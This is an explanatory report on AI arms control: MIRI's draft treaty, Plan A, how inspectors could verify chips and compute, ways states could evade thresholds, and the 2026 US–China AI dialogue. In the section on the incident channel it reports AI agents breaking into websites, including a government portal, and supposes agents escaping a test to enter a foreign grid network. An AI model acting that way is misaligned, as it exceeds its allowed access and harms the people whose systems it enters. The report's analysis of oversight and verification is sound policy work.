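If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If these measures failed or would take too long, the draft would authorise any party with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. That party would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

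Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The precedent is awkward because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks, and because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A promise by China or the United States not to retaliate if the other bombed its data centres would be hard to believe. The threat of force might deter smaller states, but enforcement between the two main parties would probably depend on reciprocity, with each resuming its own training if the other did.

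The exit clause uses the ABM Treaty's language about "extraordinary events" and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed to a rule like this, and a state leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to break it. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might increase the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but rejected this because people would lose the use of existing AI.

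### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different design, called Plan A, in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post about the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes it as "an arms control deal" at its most basic.

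MIRI's draft would stop AI from becoming more capable, while Plan A would let it advance slowly under observation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep scaling up their models at a safe pace under a "verified slowdown". Kokotajlo also wants AI research to be radically transparent and its benefits widely spread. Even under this slowdown, he thinks world output might double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

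According to a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 per cent of chips through audited sites called "whitesites". AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on making it safe. The plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology and assumes it would take anyone about ten years to assemble dangerous amounts of computing power that inspectors cannot track.

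### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a country hides 1,000 H100s and uses them to break MIRI's ceiling. The time this takes depends on four assumptions:

1. All 1,000 chips work on the same training run.
2. Each chip can perform 1.978 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers.
3. The chips achieve 50 per cent of that peak, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.
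4. They run day and night, with no breakdowns or failed attempts.

The cluster then performs 1,000 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 9.89 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 8.5 × 10²² a day, so it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of peak speed, it would need 29 days.

The next table applies the first set of assumptions to clusters of other sizes. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

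| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Legal without registration |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Mostly visible to satellites |
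| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Hard to miss |

The treaty's procedures could be too slow for a cluster of 1,000. A party that suspected such a cluster existed would first ask for an explanation, which could take five days, and the host would then have another day to admit inspectors. Even if someone noticed the cluster on the day it started, the run could be half finished when the inspectors arrived.

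The low ceiling allows for some failures of this kind. With the algorithms of 2025, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than many that already exist. The same hidden cluster would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, where two of the rival proposals set the ban. As long as the dangerous level stays far above the legal one, a small violation would do little harm, just as a few hidden missiles did little harm when there were thousands of warheads.

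Plan A would leave more room for cheating. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If governments tracked 98.5 per cent of them, about 300,000 would remain untracked. That many H100s could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 39 days. But the tracked chips would outnumber them by about 66 to one, so the monitored projects could presumably stay ahead of a secret one. MIRI's researchers reject this reasoning because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right if a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, but tracking 98.5 per cent might be enough if a larger force of well-understood AI could contain a smaller hidden one.

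### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits, and three companies supply the special memory that AI chips need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer.

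Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, follow it through packaging, testing and assembly into servers, and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. This resembles the monitoring of missile production at Votkinsk, but chips are much smaller than missiles, and inspectors cannot determine a chip's function from its length.

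Later checks could confirm that a chip had stayed where its owner said it was. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply returns within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. A study that Ansari cites estimates that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

The method depends on chip production being concentrated, which may change. China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is unrealistic today because it would be too large and complex to hide.

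### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would also have to find the millions of chips bought before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part most likely to fail. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of those, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for.

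Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, but satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

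MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is less than one six-hundredth of that. To detect anything in between, governments would have to rely on sales records, electricity bills, searches by their own police, spies and whistleblowers. Smuggling would remain a danger, since 1,000 chips are only 0.005 per cent of the world's stock. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a state that tried to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them. The United States and China would also each have to trust that the other's police were really searching.

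### Checking what the chips compute

Once chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to distinguish banned training from permitted use, such as running an existing chatbot. They also have to do it without taking the weights, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. The 2026 studies describe methods that could work together as follows:

1. Inspectors count the chips, match their serial numbers to the register and seal or film the equipment.
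2. They limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables make large training runs impractical.
3. The operator declares what each group of chips is doing. During declared training, software on the chips regularly saves a copy of the weights and computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. Inspectors receive the hash, which does not reveal the weights.
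4. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random and have the declared work repeated on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. If the results do not match the saved hashes, the declaration was false. Only the verdict needs to leave the cluster.
5. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator switches them off and inspectors check that they stay off.

Random checks could catch a fairly small deception. Suppose an operator declares 720 hours of work but secretly used 5 per cent of them for something else. If inspectors rerun 60 hours chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one false hour, using about 8 per cent of the original computation. This assumes that a false hour always fails the comparison, which nobody has yet proved. Ansari describes the protocols for proving how a model was trained as early research that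 has not been shown to be secure at full scale.

### Baker's argument and the state of the equipment

In 2023 Baker argued that checks of this kind need not be harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed. He considered only AI training on large numbers of specialised chips with verification devices built in. He compared three obstacles with their nuclear equivalents.

The first obstacle was secrecy, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was probably more sensitive than the address of a data centre. The second was cost, but he roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than states already accepted for nuclear safeguards. The third was the lack of precedents and legal powers for inspecting AI. Nuclear verification had also lacked these and started small, with research reactors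 before whole nuclear industries and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker's conclusion depended on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Three years later, neither effort is far along. Ansari rates 20 published hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

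| Readiness in April 2026, as Ansari rates it | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Needs engineering, but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by signal timing, full monitoring of chip production |
| Needs research and development | Counters on the chip that measure FLOP securely, proof of how someone trained a model, built-in off-switches |
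| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments supply cryptographic keys |

Some of the usable methods have been tested only under friendly conditions. For example, software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test against an operator trying to fool it. The EU, the United States and Britain also lack an independent technical way to check a company's claims about how much computing power it used. The ratings are Ansari's interpretation of other people's work, and secret projects may be further ahead.

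The more advanced devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread through the world's data centres. They are enforceable because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration might end between about 2032 and 2036, so the devices could arrive too late. Plan A's estimate of one or two years looks optimistic by comparison, though Scher and colleagues think engineers could fit devices to existing chips in that time if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until the devices are in place, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors in the data centres and on switching off the power. These methods are crude but available, and START I needed little more than inspectors, tape measures and satellites.

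### Better algorithms and the MIRV problem

SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which rose to as many as ten. A FLOP limit has the same weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain, like going from one warhead per missile to ten, would take just over two years.

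At that rate, the training that MIRI's draft bans today would soon fit on chips that it lets anyone own.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed to match a model trained with 10²⁴ at signing | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

By the fifth year the run would not even need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

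Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds at once for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree. The technical body could also test models trained within the limits to see whether they had become more capable than expected. These tests resemble START I's rule of assigning a new missile the largest number of warheads seen in its test flights. But lowering the thresholds means having to find smaller clusters, which are the hardest to detect, and continued lowering would eventually reach home computers. The draft therefore also restricts the research itself, and its thresholds would not last long if that restriction failed.

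Some loopholes do not require new algorithms. A developer can use a powerful old model to train a smaller new one, a method called distillation, and so keep the new training run under the limit. A model can also perform better if it uses more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough for their use alone to advance superintelligence much, but warned that checking how people use models would become much harder as the models improved. That judgement is now more than a year old, and a treaty signed today would probably have to police use as well as training.

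### Training in many places

A cheat could also spread the work over many small sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. The sites training one such model, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, so their traffic would be hard to recognise.

Sixty-three rooms with 16 H100s each would hold 1,008 chips and cost about $32 million, and none of them would have to be registered. Even if the slow connections between rooms halved the chips' efficiency, the group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection between rooms they had no right to monitor. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute,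 pointed out that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train the language model BLOOM, could similarly be disguised as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each.

It is unclear whether training spread over ordinary connections can match training in the largest data centres. For now, the method seems better suited to getting around a low threshold than to building the most powerful models. MIRI's draft would ban research on improving the method.

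### Research that leaves no physical trace

The research ban would cover better general training methods, decentralised training and faster AI chips, while allowing work on particular applications such as medicine. Satellites cannot detect work on new algorithms, which a few people can do with a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on the small number of important researchers, estimating that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Governments would keep track of where these people worked, American and Chinese officials would interview them, and whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

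This might work against a large project, which would need many people to keep quiet, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would be much weaker against a small team. The Soviet germ-weapons programme was enormous, yet the West learned its scale only from a defector. Inspectors might also catch secret research when someone tests it on a computer, as someone eventually must. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an inspector who read the code might find an unapproved one, though small experiments would escape this check.

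Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and accept that governments could misuse the power to monitor scientists, but they argue that limiting chips alone would fail as algorithms improved. Plan A would instead have researchers publish their findings, so that neither country falls behind because the other has a secret method. This would make cheating less tempting, but it would also give any hidden project the latest ideas.

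### What inspectors might take

Inspectors who can check a training run can also learn a good deal about how a rival builds AI. The same conflict between verification and secrecy limited inspections of missile bases. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could see the training code and data on site but could not remove storage devices, and their access would be logged. Sensitive places such as military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This is a sensible compromise, but a government planning to cheat would naturally choose a military data centre because fewer foreign inspectors would go there.

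The draft's rules on model weights are less careful. The technical body could demand copies of the model from any training run above 10²² FLOP, including the finished version. Under one article, parties will not gain access to models they did not train. Another requires the technical body to pass all information relevant to compliance to Washington and Beijing, unfiltered. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies to the weights before any company or army agreed to hand them over.

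Devices inside the chips could reduce the need for on-site inspections, but states might tamper with them. Ansari thinks a state could break into individual chips in a laboratory but not into thousands of them, so the devices need only show signs of tampering afterwards, as IAEA seals do. The more serious threat is that a state could hide a weakness in every chip during design or manufacture. Scher and colleagues mention mutual off-switches as a possible guard against withdrawal, but these would be even more sensitive, because each government would be letting its main rival shut down its data centres in a crisis.

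## The US–China talks on AI

MIRI's draft treaty would have the American and Chinese governments jointly run a system of inspectors and numerical limits. So far the two governments have only agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep people involved in certain military decisions.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two governments held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a ChinaTalk newsletter essay from the following week, said such talks might make each side's work more visible to the other. But it called it "absurd" to think that either government would restrain its own developers before progress had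 clearly levelled off.

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither gave up much, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. But the affirmation was about one specific decision, so both sides knew what it covered.

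### Two texts from one summit

AI returned to the agenda in September 2026 through trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what he and Trump had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

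| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

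The differences are minor. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI in general, but the Chinese government used "AI" in its own text.

The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident. At the trade talks, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the White House left that condition out of its fact sheet. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end of the channel.

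### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The channel would also let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

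Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way meeting with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover an air-defence system choosing which incoming drone to shoot down, but the second might not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the related question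 of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

The Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer. It said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no limits on military systems. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but without a Chinese text, Beijing could later say it had agreed only to the general principle.

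### Whether the dialogue met again

Neither government is known to have confirmed that the exchange due in November took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date and the level of the officials who would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and that their trade negotiators were handling the preparations. Three days before that date, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. The two governments could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen met the deadline, though Caixin evidently did not count it.

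The status of the incident channel is just as uncertain. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, but neither government is known to have named the offices that would run it or announced that it was working.

### What the hotline and the incident agreements did

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The original hotline was a teleprinter link, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in a memorandum of 20 June 1963. The memorandum specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language, and they exchanged teleprinters so that each could print the other's alphabet. Written messages were harder to misunderstand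 than a hurried conversation through interpreters, and they gave leaders time to think.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have wondered whether the United States was entering the war.

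The hotline memorandum did not require either side to report specific events, but a second agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, did. Each government promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons. It also had to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to give notice before testing a missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country.

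The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that followed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulating attacks. Officers of the two navies met every year to review incidents since the last meeting.

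Agreements like these are easier to reach than limits on weapons. Neither side has to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and neither gains much from a collision or a misread accident. Negotiators also don't have to agree on what counts as an equal balance, which took years in SALT. US presidents can usually conclude such agreements without a Senate vote.

These US–Soviet agreements came shortly before arms limits or together with them. The hotline agreement was signed less than seven weeks before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The 1971 agreement came out of the SALT talks, and the naval agreement was signed one day before SALT I. But Washington and Moscow were already negotiating about tests in 1963 and about missiles in 1971. Washington and Beijing have opened no negotiations on AI limits, so the US–Soviet sequence gives little reason to expect an AI treaty soon.

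A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries already had a telephone link in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Pentagon asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister the same day, and China refused. Moscow and Washington had kept their hotline open even when relations were very poor, but the US–China channel on AI has not yet been tested in this way.

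### Promises without limits, data or checks

| Measure | What each side undertook | How the other could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct link in working order | Regular test messages |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Report specified nuclear incidents and some missile tests | Its own radars and satellites would detect many of them |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Follow rules on distance, signals and simulated attacks | Its own crews were present; yearly naval meetings |
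| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Leave the decision to people | No agreed method |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Set up a link for AI incidents, which remain undefined | No published arrangement |
| Human control of military decisions, 2026 | Keep a person involved, according to Bessent | No agreed method and no joint text |

None of the AI measures limits how much computing power either country may use, how capable its models may become or what it may build for its armed forces. They do not require either government to declare its data centres, chips or training of new models, so there are no declared figures to check by inspection or satellite. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the understanding on military AI.

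The lack of data matters even for a simple warning. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, described a case in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and the affected government has to be convinced that the breach was not a deliberate attack. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal.

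Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese electricity company. Washington could warn Beijing only after the American company had noticed and told the government, and officials had decided that the break-in counted as an incident. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. In 1967 Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could see where the American aircraft went, but to support a claim about an AI agent, the United States might have to hand over records of what the agent did. Those records could reveal how the model worked or how American companies test for hacking.

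*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in September by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account of Chinese state television, proposed filling some of these gaps. It called for the November round to define a "major risk" and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The two sides would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The commentary argued that without reports, nobody could collect the cases needed to learn how the risks develop. Rules like these would bring the channel close to the 1971 agreement, but they would still place no limit on AI itself.

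### The American position

The Trump administration accepts talks with China but objects to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump's main reason is economic. In remarks quoted by VOA, he called AI "almost completely good" and said Washington would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential. Earlier in the autumn, he dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up.

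Trump's tone changed in Shenzhen. He told Fox News there that he and Xi both favoured "reasonable rules" aimed at safety, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Back in Washington, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

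Trump's statements can be partly reconciled. A two-country treaty modeled on SALT would create no global regulator, so Kratsios's objection would not apply. But Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and a limit on training would do that.

Bessent also gives the United States' lead in AI as a reason for talking now. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he thinks there would probably be no discussions if China were leading, and that he hopes to spread American practices and values to the rest of the world. Graybeal observed something similar about 1964, when the Soviet Union refused to freeze its missile numbers while it was behind. The American lead may make Washington more comfortable with talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reject any limit that would preserve the gap.

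### The Chinese position

China supports dialogue and human control but has rejected calls to slow development. When Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called in September for the leading developers to slow down, Chinese leaders and state media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to secure an American advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Xi told Trump that month that the two countries could discuss AI's risks and benefits and jointly guard against its malicious use. This is a narrower aim than Amodei's because it does not address the pace of development.

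Beijing also objects to US chip export controls. A China Daily editorial of 12 November argued that the United States contradicted itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. These controls are the main limits on computing power between the two countries, and China never agreed to them. Washington defends them as a way to keep its lead over Chinese models that it considers dangerous. Beijing could see an American proposal to cap training as an extension of the same policy.

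The two governments also differ on who should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wanted more countries to have a voice, since AI will affect them all, while Kratsios fears any move toward wider participation.

### The employees' letter

Some employees of AI companies want governments to go further. In July 2026, they signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", requesting international tools to pace AI development. They were requesting less than an immediate slowdown, because governments could develop the tools before agreeing on when to use them. Seismologists similarly worked on detection methods for two decades before negotiators needed them for the nuclear test ban.

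Amodei made a related argument in September, saying that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. But he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether he was proposing to limit both countries or to keep China permanently in second place.

Trump's charge of a conspiracy to help China and the Chinese charge of an American trick both concern a slowdown that would restrict one side more than the other. In principle, a reciprocal limit that each side could verify would address both charges. Neither government has proposed one. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20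 summit in Miami.

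## Where AI differs from nuclear weapons as a subject of treaties

If the United States and China wanted a treaty limiting AI, they would face problems that the nuclear negotiators did not, though a few things would be easier. The table compares the two technologies on eight conditions that mattered in the nuclear cases.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in 2026 | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
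| Agreement about the danger | Each superpower knew the other could destroy it | Governments and experts disagree | Hurts |
| Rough parity | The Soviet Union had nearly caught up by 1969 | China is probably some months behind | Hurts negotiation, helps enforcement |
| Value of a lead | Small once each side had thousands of warheads | Possibly decisive | Hurts |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mostly hurts |
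| Civilian use | Mainly power reactors | Most of the economy | Mostly hurts |
| Capable actors | Two superpowers, later nine nuclear powers | Two leading countries, many developers behind them | Helps at the frontier, hurts below it |
| Ease of copying | Each warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium | A finished model is a computer file | Hurts |
| Pace of change | A new missile takes years | New models appear within months | Hurts |

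### Disagreement about the danger

Schelling's theory of cooperation between enemies depends on shared fear, though such fear does not guarantee a treaty. By 1963 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs and knew what a war would do to them.

No comparable event has settled the argument about how dangerous AI is. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two groups of experts. One includes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks, including that AI takes over human decision-making. The other sees little hard evidence of a threat to human existence and expects serious but limited trouble, such as failures in infrastructure that AI runs. Trump and the Chinese leadership have both dismissed the gravest warnings, each suspecting a trick to benefit the other country.

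### What a lead is worth

States rarely give up weapons they find useful. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet the great powers have agreed to ban only chemical weapons, which have less military value. AI is a poor candidate for a treaty by this standard, because many armed forces expect it to transform war.

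A few months' lead in AI might also matter far more than a few extra warheads did. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The leading country's AI might then improve so fast that no rival could catch up. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose criticisms the paper answers, doubted that the United States or China could pull so far ahead, since the two were probably only months apart. Nobody knows who is right, but a government that suspects a lead would be decisive has a strong reason to cheat on a treaty.

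The size of the present gap is also uncertain. In a 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the leader four to eight months ahead of its follower. The economist Li Gan, who builds on this scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats the figure as an illustration rather than a measurement.

Like the Soviet Union before SALT, China has reason to refuse a freeze on AI development while it is behind. If it caught up, it might be more willing to negotiate, but the treaty would be harder to enforce. A few hidden missiles could not disarm a superpower, but if two countries paused at the same level of AI, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead.

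### Companies, customers and copies

Reagan and Gorbachev could promise to destroy missiles because their governments owned them, but an American president who promised to stop large AI training runs would need the legal power to make companies obey. Eoin McNamara adds that profit and safety sometimes conflict, and that the experts who would help write the rules are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. One advantage of private employment is that AI workers can call publicly for restraint more easily than scientists in secret weapons laboratories could.

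Because AI has civilian uses, countries give up more by restricting it. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think that a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century agreement not to industrialise. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while the same AI chips can serve a hospital or a weapons designer. However, civilian benefits give negotiators something to trade, as access to peaceful nuclear technology did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

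Limits on military AI are also hard to verify, because a weapon with AI may look exactly like one without it, and its owner can install new software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that treaties limit features inspectors can observe. For instance, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, not only autonomous ones, just as the INF Treaty banned missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. This would work for some weapons but not for a model in a data centre, where inspectors would have to count chips and check what they compute.

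According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that a first AI agreement would need few signatures because only two countries lead the field, and they called China the only other AI superpower. They also noted that AI is digital and that small laboratories can advance it. The point about small laboratories is only partly true of the most powerful models, which need billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But once a model exists, anyone who obtains its weights can run it on far fewer chips. Nobody can prove to an inspector that every copy of those weights has been deleted, whereas INF inspectors could watch a crew crush a missile.

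### Rules that go out of date

START I took nine years from proposal to signature. If the computing power available for AI doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about 260,000-fold (2¹⁸) during talks of that length. A limit based on the technology available when talks began would make little sense by the time the treaty was signed.

The drafters of earlier treaties on new weapons also misjudged how the technology would develop. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed. A 1907 ban on bombing "undefended" cities assumed that air defences would work much better than they did. Lamberth and Scharre prefer the approach of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power, so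 better lasers have not made it obsolete. A rule about the purpose of AI training would last longer than a compute threshold, but it would be much harder for inspectors to check. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that states can sometimes ban a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it, which is a reason to start early despite the uncertainty.

### Gan's model of a pause

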